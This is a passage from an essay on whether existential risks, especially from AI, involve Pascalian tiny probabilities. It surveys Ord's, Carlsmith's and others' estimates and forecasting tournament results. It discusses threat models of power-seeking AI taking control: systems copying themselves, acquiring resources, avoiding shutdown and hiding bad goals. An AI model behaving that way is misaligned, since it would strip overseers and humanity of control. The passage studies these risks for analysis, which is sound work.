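just as someone who maximises expected value would. If the chance of catastrophe were below 0.01%, she would ignore it altogether. She would also ignore a future of 10¹⁶ lives if its chance were that low. Against this version of discounting, then, it is relevant to reply that the baseline risk isn't tiny, even though the donor's own effect on it is. People who want to exclude the donation have to ignore small differences in probability as well, which leads to the circle in Tarsney's series of a million deals.

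### What seatbelts show

*Some thoughts on fanaticism* objects that wearing a seatbelt involves almost no sacrifice, and compares it to picking up a lottery ticket from the ground. Fanaticism requires people to sacrifice arbitrarily much for a tiny chance, and their willingness to wear seatbelts is no evidence that they should.

The essay supposes that $100 million could either save 100,000 people alive today or buy a one-in-a-million chance of saving 10¹⁴ future lives. Choosing the gamble sacrifices 100,000 lives, a billionth of the possible gain. For a seatbelt to be a fair comparison, the nuisance of putting it on would have to be about a billionth as bad as dying, and the essay's author doubts that it is. But someone with 50 years left to live has about 1.6 billion seconds, and a billionth of that is 1.6 seconds, roughly the time it takes to fasten a seatbelt, so the proportions are about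 right when measured in time. The objection still has force, because losing two seconds is nothing like letting 100,000 people die, and people who accept the first trade may reasonably refuse the second.

Lewis's examples involve real costs, since airlines pay for spare engines and pilot training. A precaution that prevents a one-in-a-million crash has only a tiny chance of saving lives on a single flight. However, there are millions of flights a year, so it will almost certainly save lives sooner or later.

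Asteroid defence is a better test because it guards against a single event that probably won't happen in the next century whatever we do. Astronomers have worked on it for decades, and Lewis thinks most people are glad that they do. He allows that society may spend too much on such risks, but says that would be because the costs outweigh the expected benefits, not because the probabilities are too small to consider.

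### Weak evidence as the mark of a Pascalian probability

A commenter on Lewis's post proposed a different criterion, under which a probability is Pascalian only if it is both extremely small and so poorly supported that it could easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude. In such cases, Karnofsky's adjustment would drastically shrink the expected value. But the commenter would accept and act on a one-in-a-trillion chance that a new tracking programme would avert extinction, if astronomers had derived that figure from robust statistical models based on extensive observation.

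This explains why the mugger's offer seems so much worse than asteroid defence. Bostrom's Pascal has no data to support his estimate of one in 10 quadrillion, and could as easily have said one in 10³⁰. *Tiny probabilities of great value* describes a related rule, knowledge-based discounting, under which you set aside whatever you know to be false and then maximise expected value. If Pascal knows the mugger is lying, he can ignore the offer without deciding which probabilities are too small to consider.

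AI safety fares worse under this criterion than under a simple threshold. Another commenter on Lewis's post pointed out that we have good bounds on the odds of plane crashes, but not on the odds that a year of someone's safety research will prevent a catastrophe. An estimate might multiply five quantities, each uncertain by a factor of ten, and would be off by a factor of 100,000 if all five were wrong by that much in the same direction. Lewis agreed that weak evidence matters but preferred to account for it in the probability estimate. In his view, a sceptic might cut an estimate of AI risk by several orders of magnitude because the idea seems outlandish, but should then take the reduced estimate seriously.

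Another commenter suggested identifying a Pascal's mugging by checking whether the same reasoning supports the opposite action equally well. In one of his examples, a prophet named Cassie has made 100 specific predictions, all correct, and now says her country will probably explode. Everyone can save it by stamping the correct foot, but stamping the wrong one will destroy it, and nobody knows which is which. By this test, a campaign to stamp the left foot would be a Pascal's mugging even though the danger is extremely likely, but asking Cassie which foot to stamp would not be.

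These tests are useful when we don't know the odds, which is nearly always the case with existential risk. But they don't answer the philosophers' question, because many people would refuse to let someone die for a 10⁻²⁶ chance of saving 10²⁷ others even if they knew the probability exactly.

### Long shots that almost every theory favours

Tarsney's threshold of about one in a billion is based on stochastic dominance, a principle that almost every decision theory satisfies, rather than on intuitions about small numbers. Wilkinson's Egyptian argument uses the same principle. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some level. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The second ticket is worse if the coin lands heads, but it still dominates the first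 because both offer the same chance of winning at least $1 and only the second offers any chance of winning $2.

On its own, the principle gives little guidance about risk. For example, neither option dominates in a choice between doing nothing and taking a gamble with an equal chance of saving two lives or causing one death. The gamble has a better chance of saving two lives but also a greater chance of causing a death.

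Tarsney's insight is that this can change once we count everything else of value in the universe. Nobody knows how many people, animals or aliens there are, or how well their lives go. Let B be the unknown value of everything our choice can't affect, measured in lives, and pick any total x. The gamble lifts the total from below x to at least x if we win and B was less than two lives short. It drops the total below x if we lose and B was less than one life above x. The chances are

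½ × P(x − 2 ≤ B < x) of moving up past x

½ × P(x ≤ B < x + 1) of falling below x

If our uncertainty about B is spread widely enough, B's probability density is almost flat over a few lives. The first range is twice as wide as the second, so moving up is about twice as likely as falling. This holds for every x, so the gamble dominates doing nothing. In general, with enough background uncertainty, any option with a higher expected value than its rivals dominates them.

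But tiny probabilities need far more of this uncertainty. Compare saving one life for certain with a long shot that has a probability p of saving an astronomical number, a. Their effects on the chance of reaching x are

sure thing: P(x − 1 ≤ B < x)

long shot: p × P(x − a ≤ B < x), which is never more than p

The long shot can dominate only if, for every x, it raises the chance of reaching x by at least as much as the sure thing does. Suppose the narrowest range that has a 50% chance of containing B is a billion lives wide. Near the middle of that range, the sure thing raises the chance of reaching x by roughly one in a billion. If p is much smaller than that, the long shot can't dominate, however large a is. But if a project has a much better than one-in-a-billion chance of securing a vast future, almost any theory must rank it above saving one life. At 10⁻³⁰, stochastic dominance doesn't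 require that ranking, and Tarsney thinks we may plausibly choose the sure thing.

The gap between ordinary and Pascalian gambles appears even when the background uncertainty is small. Tarsney works through a case in which we are 95% sure that B lies within 500 lives of its central estimate. A gamble has a 50% chance of causing one death and a smaller chance of saving people:

| Lives saved if the gamble succeeds | Chance of success needed for a higher expected value | Chance needed to dominate doing nothing |
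|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 25.2% |
| 2,000 | 0.025% | 0.3% |

The argument rests on several assumptions:

- We care, at least in part, about the total amount of value in the universe.
- That total is the sum of B and whatever our choice adds.
- B is independent of which option we choose and how it turns out.
- The probability of extreme values of B doesn't fall off too fast. In technical terms, its distribution has exponential or heavier tails.
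- Our uncertainty about B is large, at least a billion lives wide for the one-in-a-billion line.

Tarsney considers the assumptions about the tails and width modest. Cosmologists know of no upper limit on the size of the universe, or therefore on the number of beings in it. Giving any credence to a heavy-tailed distribution also makes our overall distribution heavy-tailed, because the heaviest tail dominates the average far from the centre.

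The argument is harder to apply if the universe is infinite. Tarsney admits he has little to say about that, but thinks infinite worlds are an even bigger problem for expected value reasoning. Someone who doesn't care about total value, and wants only to help people alive today, can also reject the argument.

The line depends on how wide our uncertainty about B is and on what else we could do. Shivani's $10,000 would save about three lives if she bought malaria nets, so if our uncertainty is a billion lives wide, the line for her is about 3 in a billion. Her gift to AI safety would cut the risk by only 1 in 10 billion, so she may still buy the nets. But Tarsney thinks our uncertainty is much more than a billion lives wide. If it is a trillion lives wide, the line falls to about 3 in a trillion, and on the same illustrative figures her gift to AI safety would dominate.

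## The probabilities of catastrophe that leading effective altruists state

Prominent effective altruists who estimate existential risk usually put it far above the disputed range of 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹⁶. Their estimates for AI run from a deliberately cautious 0.1% to near certainty, with many around 10%. These estimates are of the probability that a catastrophe happens, not that a donor or researcher can prevent one.

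### Ord's one in six

Ord's *The Precipice* has the most complete set of estimates. He gives the chance that each danger causes an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years:

| Danger | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-caused dangers | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-caused dangers, such as nanotechnology or a permanent dystopia | 1 in 50 |
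| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in a million |
| Exploding stars | 1 in a billion |
| **All of them together** | **1 in 6** |

Ord's separate figures add up to 19%, or 18% if the dangers are independent and we avoid counting the same lost future twice. That is close to one in six, given how heavily he rounds. He warns that his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low.

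Nearly all of Ord's total comes from the four rows with the least data behind them: AI, engineered pandemics and the two catch-all categories. Excluding AI alone leaves a total of about 9%, and excluding all four leaves only 0.3%.

In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord said the evidence is best for natural dangers, because our species has already survived them for about 2,000 centuries. If they had carried a 1% risk per century, the chance of lasting this long would have been 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 in a billion, so the true risk must be much lower.

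Our long survival tells us little about dangers that people have only just created. Ord thinks engineered pandemics are far more dangerous than natural ones because someone may design a pathogen to kill everyone. Natural selection favours pathogens that spread, and they kill their hosts only as far as that helps. For AI, he multiplied two judgments. He gave a 50% chance that we create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that, if we do, we lose control of our future:

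0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

He told his interviewers that he had kept these subjective estimates apart from the scientific figures in the rest of the book, and didn't think the evidence would compel readers to accept the estimates. He gave numbers because calling a risk "serious" could mean that its probability was one in a million or something much higher.

His estimate of one in six already allows for the efforts he expects people to make. If humanity mostly kept ignoring these dangers, he would put the total at one in three, which is closer to the baseline risk. He compared this to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which we will probably remove.

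Ord hasn't published a new table since then, but he has said how his views have changed. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, he said of his estimates for the four biggest risks he discussed that "none of them have moved that far". He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, because the worst emissions scenarios now looked unlikely and scientists had narrowed the range of warming they expected. He thought the risk from nuclear war had risen after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, with the last arms control treaty between the United States and Russia about to expire.

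He thought it was unclear whether the risks from pandemics and AI had risen or fallen. He found it encouraging that language models learn a great deal about human values from what people have written. Governments had also begun to take AI risk seriously. But the largest technology companies were now racing each other, which he thought would push AI developers to take more risks.

In July 2026 he gave another interview, which 80000_Hours summarised in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026). He gave 2038 as his median date for transformative AI, by which he means AI capable of taking over the world and at least doubling the pace of science. His 80% interval ran from about three years away to more than a hundred.

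If the two ends of that interval are equally likely, he now puts the chance of such AI within a century at just under 90%. Combined with his earlier estimate of a 20% chance of losing control, this would put the risk from AI at nearly 18% instead of 10%. That figure is only calculated from his dates, and he may have revised the 20% too. He also pointed out that even a 1% chance of extinction means about 80 million expected deaths, more than in the Second World War.

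### What other leaders have said

The philosophers Greaves and MacAskill give the lowest figure, as a cautious minimum rather than their best guess. They write that "even a highly conservative assessment" would give at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction, or worse, over the coming century. They also say that experts tend to put the risk at 1–10%.

They are just as cautious about pandemics. They cite a study that used three methods to estimate the risk of an extinction-level pandemic this century, with results from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50. They leave out the method with the highest estimates and take the geometric mean of the other two to get 1 in 22,000. An ordinary average would have been much higher, because the largest estimate would dominate it. Ord's figure for engineered pandemics is over 700 times as high, although he also counts catastrophes that fall short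 of extinction.

Lists of p(doom) figures give MacAskill's estimate as 1–10%, citing a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, but they don't specify which outcome or period he meant.

In a 2022 essay, *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, Karnofsky imagined transformative AI arriving soon in a world much like the present one. He wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover in that scenario below 10% or above 90%. That range shows which estimates he considers reasonable, but not what his own was.

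Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who worked for Open Philanthropy, published a detailed calculation in 2021, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which put the chance of an existential catastrophe from such AI by 2070 at about 5%. A year later he raised this to more than 10%. In November 2025 he announced his move to the AI company Anthropic in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, and again put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits.

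Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, answered Carlsmith's questions in a 2021 review of the report and arrived at a probability of catastrophe above 77%. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die. They present this as a prediction rather than a risk and give no percentage.

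Two older estimates are mainly of historical interest. In his 2002 paper on existential risk, Bostrom wrote that it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%. In a 2017 profile of AI risk, 80,000 Hours estimated a 1–10% chance of a serious catastrophe caused by AI within a century.

| Who | Event | Period | Figure | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | AI destroys humanity's future | None given | At least 10% | 2025 | *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* |
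| Yudkowsky and Soares | Everyone dies, if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods | None given | Near certainty, no number | 2025 | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe from any cause | 100 years | 1 in 6 | 2020 | *The Precipice* |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | 100 years | 1 in 10 | 2020, little changed in 2024 | *The Precipice*; Ord |
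| Karnofsky | AI takeover, if transformative AI comes very soon | None given | 10–90% | 2022 (historical) | His essay on aligning transformative AI |
| Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070 | 5%, then over 10% | 2021 and 2022 (historical) | *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* |
| Soares | The same | By 2070 | Over 77% | 2021 (historical) | His review of Carlsmith |
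| Greaves and MacAskill | AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction | 100 years | At least 0.1% | 2021 (historical) | Greaves and MacAskill |
| 80,000 Hours | Serious catastrophe caused by AI | 100 years | 1–10% | 2017 (historical) | Its profile of AI risk |
| Bostrom | Existential disaster from any cause | None given | At least 25% | 2002 (historical) | His paper on existential risk |

### Why the figures are hard to compare

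Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that some people use "doom" to mean that every human dies, while others also use it for the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control.

One person's estimate can more than double depending on which outcome it covers. In *My views on "doom"* (2023), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover, a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of building powerful AI, and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future within those ten years.

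The number of lives at stake also depends on the outcome. Extinction would kill all 8 billion people alive today, but an AI that took power might leave many of them alive. Greaves and MacAskill also describe takeovers in which AI settles other stars and creates vast numbers of new minds, most of them artificial. The loss would then depend on how well those minds' lives went, so multiplying the probability of takeover by a number of future lives lost would give the wrong answer.

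The period an estimate covers matters just as much. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Ord's estimate of 10% for AI covers a century and includes outcomes that people survive. Spread evenly, that is about 1% per decade.

Some estimates also assume that advanced AI arrives. Ord's 20% applies only if we build something more intelligent than humanity, and his 10% includes the chance that we don't, so the two figures are consistent. Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain of catastrophe only if superintelligence is built, so their prediction could be right even if governments permanently banned superintelligence and nobody died from it.

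Other estimates assume that people do little about the problem. When Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, compared his view with Ord's, he put the risk from AI at 1 in 10, assuming that longtermists took no action. If their work could halve the risk, he said, his overall estimate would be 1 in 20, which is half of Ord's overall estimate of 1 in 10.

People also differ over which routes to catastrophe they count. Carlsmith considers only AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended, so his 5% leaves out, for example, a dictator who uses obedient AI to rule forever. Ord concentrates on an AI system that seizes control, but he also discusses deliberate misuse and a gradual handover of power to machines. It isn't clear how much of his 10% comes from these other two routes.

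Finally, some people adjust their figures towards those of other experts. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel prize-winning AI researcher, said in 2024 that his own impression of the risk was above 50%, but that he would say 10–20% after taking other people's opinions into account. Two people may seem to disagree more than they do if one reports their own impression and the other reports an adjusted figure.

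### How Carlsmith reached 5%

Carlsmith broke the catastrophe into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming all the earlier ones had happened. His calculation concerns AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from having more power, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as research or persuasion.

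| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Making systems that don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than making ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
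| 5. This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying the steps makes it easy to see where people disagree. Someone who is now sure of the first two steps, but accepts Carlsmith's other figures, gets

0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 9.9%

which is almost double his original answer. Doubling the chances at steps 3 and 5 from 40% to 80% would quadruple it, to about 21%.

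Fairly modest differences in the chance given to each step can make a huge difference to the final probability. If all six chances were the same, each would have to be about 61% to give Carlsmith's 5%, and about 96% to give Soares's 77%. If each were 10%, the result would be exactly one in a million, Lewis's conservative limit. So a sceptic can reach a Pascalian probability without giving any step an absurdly low chance, but has to doubt all of them quite strongly.

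The result also depends on the list of steps. Yudkowsky criticizes people who list everything that has to go right and forget the other routes to the same outcome, and his criticism also applies to lists of things that have to go wrong. Carlsmith's 5% covers only one family of catastrophes, so the total risk from AI could be higher.

### How far the estimates are above the thresholds

One in six is about 170,000 times Lewis's limit, and even Greaves and MacAskill's 0.1% is 1,000 times that limit. The strictest of the thresholds is Buffon's 1 in 10,000, and the most permissive is Monton's one in 2 quadrillion:

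| Estimate | Times Buffon's threshold | Times Lewis's limit | Times Monton's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, all causes: 1 in 6 | 1,700 | 170,000 | 330 trillion |
| Ord, AI: 1 in 10 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 200 trillion |
| Carlsmith's 2021 figure: 5% | 500 | 50,000 | 100 trillion |
| Greaves and MacAskill, AI: 0.1% | 10 | 1,000 | 2 trillion |
| Greaves and MacAskill, pandemics: 1 in 22,000 | 0.45 | 45 | 91 billion |
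| A large asteroid strike: 1 in 150 million | 0.00007 | 0.007 | 13 million |
| Ord, exploding stars: 1 in a billion | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 2 million |

Every AI estimate exceeds even Buffon's threshold. The estimates that do not exceed the thresholds are mostly for natural dangers. Ord's estimate for exploding stars is a thousandth of Lewis's limit, and his estimate for asteroids and comets equals it.

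Greaves and MacAskill, citing Ord's book, put the chance that an asteroid more than 10 kilometres across hits Earth in the next hundred years at 1 in 150 million. Some people might survive the impact. If the chance of extinction after a strike is 1%, as Greaves and MacAskill assume, the extinction risk is only 1 in 15 billion.

Ord's overall figure for asteroids and comets is much higher because it covers more objects. Asteroids between 1 and 10 kilometres across might also cause an existential catastrophe, and astronomers haven't found them all. Large comets are about as likely to hit us as large asteroids were before the search began, and they are harder to spot and deflect.

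The estimated chance of a large asteroid strike is so small partly because people took the danger seriously enough to investigate it. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the chance is about 1 in 1.5 million in an average century. Astronomers then tracked the large asteroids that come near Earth and found none on course to hit us in the next hundred years. This cut the estimate for that period by a factor of about 100, although nobody had changed any asteroid's path. If astronomers had ignored the original risk as Pascalian, they would not have learned that it was even smaller.

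Most of these estimates cover decades, while people face everyday risks on a single flight or car journey. Spread evenly over a century, a one-in-six risk is about 1 in 550 per year, or 5 in a million per day, so even one day's share is above Lewis's limit. A 0.1% risk is only 3 in 100 million per day, which is below the limit, but it is about 1 in 100,000 per year, which is ten times the limit, so Lewis would still count it as large enough to act on.

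## Whether those estimates can be trusted, and how far they could fall

People outside effective altruism tend to give lower estimates than Ord, but most of their figures are still far above the probabilities usually called Pascalian. The main exception comes from an experiment that asked members of the public about extinction in two ways, and the answers differed by a factor of several hundred thousand.

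### The persuasion tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, and most of the others were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or existential risk in general. From June to October they made forecasts, first alone and then in teams, explained their reasoning and tried to change each other's minds.

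The organisers paid prizes for explanations that teammates found useful. They also rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say, because nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction.

The medians for dangers of every kind come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, gave the AI figures in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

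| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10% of humanity dies within five years, from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

Ord's 10% estimate for AI is about three times the AI experts' figure and 26 times the superforecasters'. The real disagreement is probably smaller, because Ord also counts catastrophes that people survive.

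Few participants changed their minds during months of argument. The AI experts' estimate was twelve times the superforecasters' at the start (6% against 0.5%) and eight times at the end. Karger wasn't sure that persuasion had narrowed the gap, since the experts may have been reacting to the news.

He recalled experts who said they had taken their forecasts from Ord's book, and superforecasters who replied that this was just one philosopher's opinion. To the extent that experts relied on Ord, their median isn't independent support for his estimate. The tournament's briefing on AI may have had a similar effect, because it listed seven earlier forecasts, four of which were exactly 5%. But one participant, who put the risk at 22%, suspected that such lists lowered people's estimates, because nobody wanted to sound more alarmed than Ord.

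In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, and did so more freely when they would not soon be proved wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

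The institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. The median estimate of the risk by 2100 was about 25% in the worried group and 0.1% in the sceptical group. After 50 to 100 hours of work each, they understood one another's arguments but still disagreed. They looked for events before 2030 that might resolve the disagreement, but expected the best one to narrow the 25-point gap by only about one percentage point.

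Yet both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100 (88% and 90%). They also gave similar chances that AI would cause extinction or a comparable disaster within the next thousand years, 40% among the worried and 30% among the sceptics. Comparable disasters included the loss of half the world's population and a large fall in wellbeing. So the sceptics' estimate of 0.1% is low mostly because they think the danger is further away. They would raise it to 1% if independent evaluators found that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown.

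### How the shorter forecasts turned out

By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer. Both groups had underestimated AI, and the superforecasters had done so by more:

| What AI achieved | Probability the experts gave | Probability the superforecasters gave |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
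| Its score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

This is a reason to doubt the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, which was low partly because they doubted that AI would become powerful soon. When the organisers asked them to assume that human-level or transformative AI would arrive by 2070, they raised their estimate of the extinction risk to about 1%.

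It is a weaker reason to trust the experts. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and the typical member of each did worse than a simple forecast that nothing would change. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. For example, the experts expected machines to remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the real figure was 0.01 million. The institute found no correlation between a person's accuracy on these questions and their view of long-term risks.

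The next large batch of answers to the forecasting questions is due in 2030. Forecasters who do well on those still won't have shown any skill at predicting extinction. Nobody can have a track record at that, because no one would be alive to see that a forecast of zero risk was wrong.

### Forecasts from 2026

The institute now surveys a standing panel several times a year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a round from May and June 2026, in which AI experts estimated the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, meaning the death of over 10% of humanity within five years. They answered for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The medians were:

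| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Most such catastrophes would leave survivors, so the 10% is not an estimate of existential risk, although it happens to equal Ord's estimate. In the 2022 tournament, the median chance of extinction was between a ninth and a third of the median chance of catastrophe. If the same proportions held here, the rapid scenario would carry an extinction risk of roughly 1–3% by 2100. This conversion is rough because the proportions come from forecasts about all dangers combined.

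The forecasters agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and companies less time to adapt. Some thought a smaller disaster would come first and frighten governments into acting. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%.

### What AI researchers say

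*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in the newest survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. That suggests concern, but the survey was about policy, so it doesn't show how likely they think a catastrophe is.

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI is the longest-running survey series that asks for probabilities. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, though the 2024 results were not yet out in October 2025. In the 2023 round, 1,321 of the 2,778 participating researchers answered a question about the probability that AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much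 higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

Small changes in the question changed researchers' estimates. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers, depending on the version of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. For the version that produced the 51.4% figure, the median estimate must have been at least 10%, twice the usual 5%.

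About 14% of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited to take the survey responded, compared with 17% in 2022. Researchers worried about AI may have been more willing to answer. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions were written from the perspective of an "AI-doomer".

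But non-response can lower the average only so far. Suppose that everyone except the 1,321 people who answered the extinction question would have said exactly zero. The average across everyone invited would then be

1,321 ÷ 20,000 × 16.2% = 1.1%

That is still over 10,000 times Lewis's limit of one in a million, so anyone who gave each researcher's opinion equal weight would have to take the risk seriously. The median would be zero, though, so a sceptic could fairly say that most researchers weren't worried.

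It is harder to say how researchers rank extinction among their concerns. *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), published on the anonymous website Intelligibberish, reports that a University College London survey asked researchers open-ended questions about AI, and only 3% raised existential risk. More named misinformation, surveillance and lost jobs. Even if the figure is right, a researcher who doesn't mention extinction unprompted may still give it a 5% chance when asked.

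AI systems' own estimates are little help. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 language models from 33 developers, when asked the 2023 question, gave answers centred on about 10%. Language models learn from what people write, including people who quote Ord, so their answers are hardly independent.

### The effect of offering smaller numbers

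Karger's institute also surveyed several hundred members of the public. At first they put extinction by 2100 at 5% and extinction caused by AI at 2%, between the superforecasters' estimates and the experts'. The organisers then asked the same people again, this time giving them a list of eight to ten unlikely events with their true probabilities. The median for extinction fell to 1 in 15 million. The median for extinction caused by AI fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower than before.

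Karger thinks that people who say "2%" often mean only that something is unlikely, and can't tell 2% from 1 in 300,000. He mentioned an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was an optimist about AI and put the chance of it causing human extinction at about 15%.

The lower answers may be no more reliable. When the organisers removed the smallest probabilities from the list, several people chose the smallest one left. They may have been using whichever option was smallest to mean "very unlikely".

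Nobody has yet tried this on the tournament's experts or superforecasters. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, an employee guessed that the effect would be weaker for them, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to thinking about probabilities. A critic answered that a weaker effect could still be enormous, and imagined the experts' answers falling by a factor of 10,000 and the superforecasters' by a factor of 1,000. On the tournament's AI figures, that would give

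3% ÷ 10,000 = 1 in 330,000

0.38% ÷ 1,000 = 1 in 260,000

Even these estimates are above one in a million. The experts' estimates would fall below Lewis's limit only if the effect were at least 30,000-fold. The effect on the public was 20 times larger than that, so nobody can rule it out for the experts until someone runs the experiment.

### Do worried people choose this work?

Someone who thinks AI has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone will rarely spend a career on preventing it. The field therefore attracts people with high estimates, and would do so even if the true risk were low. In a February 2026 survey of 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders and thinkers in the field, the median probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. People at a public event on the subject at Harvard gave even higher estimates, with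 a mean of 50.5% before the event began, though *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* notes that the question they answered differed slightly from the researchers'.

The tournament had the same problem. About 42% of its experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, as had 9% of the superforecasters. Half of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and one commenter suspected that those who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas.

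Greaves and MacAskill reply that AI researchers in general didn't choose their jobs because they feared extinction. They point out that the median estimate was 5% both in the 2016 survey of AI researchers and at an earlier conference on global catastrophes, which one would expect to attract worried people. This is some evidence that selection doesn't fully explain the estimates, although the survey's respondents were also self-selected.

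Selection can also work the other way. People who find the subject silly are unlikely to study the arguments, and superforecasters may have learned from past hype to expect little from AI. In Astral Codex Ten's *the extinction tournament*, Scott Alexander wondered whether tournaments bias forecasters downwards, because nobody can be rewarded for correctly predicting the end of the world. These possible biases are reasons to trust each group less, but they don't show which group is closer to the truth.

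### Disputed arguments for the risk

Thorstad has written a series of essays arguing that effective altruists exaggerate existential risks. Most recently, he has criticized instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AI will seek power because power helps with almost any goal. This idea supports two of the six steps in Carlsmith's calculation: that it is hard to build AI that doesn't seek power, and that some systems will go on to seek it.

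In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that this is enough to conclude that AI will disempower humanity. Money is useful for most of his goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. One also has to show that many AI systems would want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that they would take it from everyone permanently.

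Thorstad doubts that the usual evidence shows this. AI systems do learn goals that their designers didn't intend. One system, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys and ignored the chests. But caring slightly too much about green tea would also be an unintended goal, and nobody expects an AI with that goal to overthrow humanity. He argues that the worst known failures come from simple systems with crude goals, and that systems trained on most of human knowledge are less likely to make such mistakes.

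He tested this on GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best language model. He told it to imagine that it was superintelligent and only wanted to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and explained why this would be wrong. He also examines mathematical theorems that are said to show that AI agents will tend to seek power, and argues that they don't establish the extreme version either.

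The test shows that a model can recognise a moral objection when asked about one. It is much weaker evidence of how a more capable system would act unprompted, and Thorstad acknowledges that a system with bad goals would have reason to hide them.

His conclusion is also that the main arguments fail to prove their point, which is different from showing that the risk is tiny. Suppose someone finds him so convincing that they cut Carlsmith's figure for the difficulty of building safe AI from 40% to 5%, and his figure for power-seeking from 65% to 10%. Carlsmith's calculation then gives

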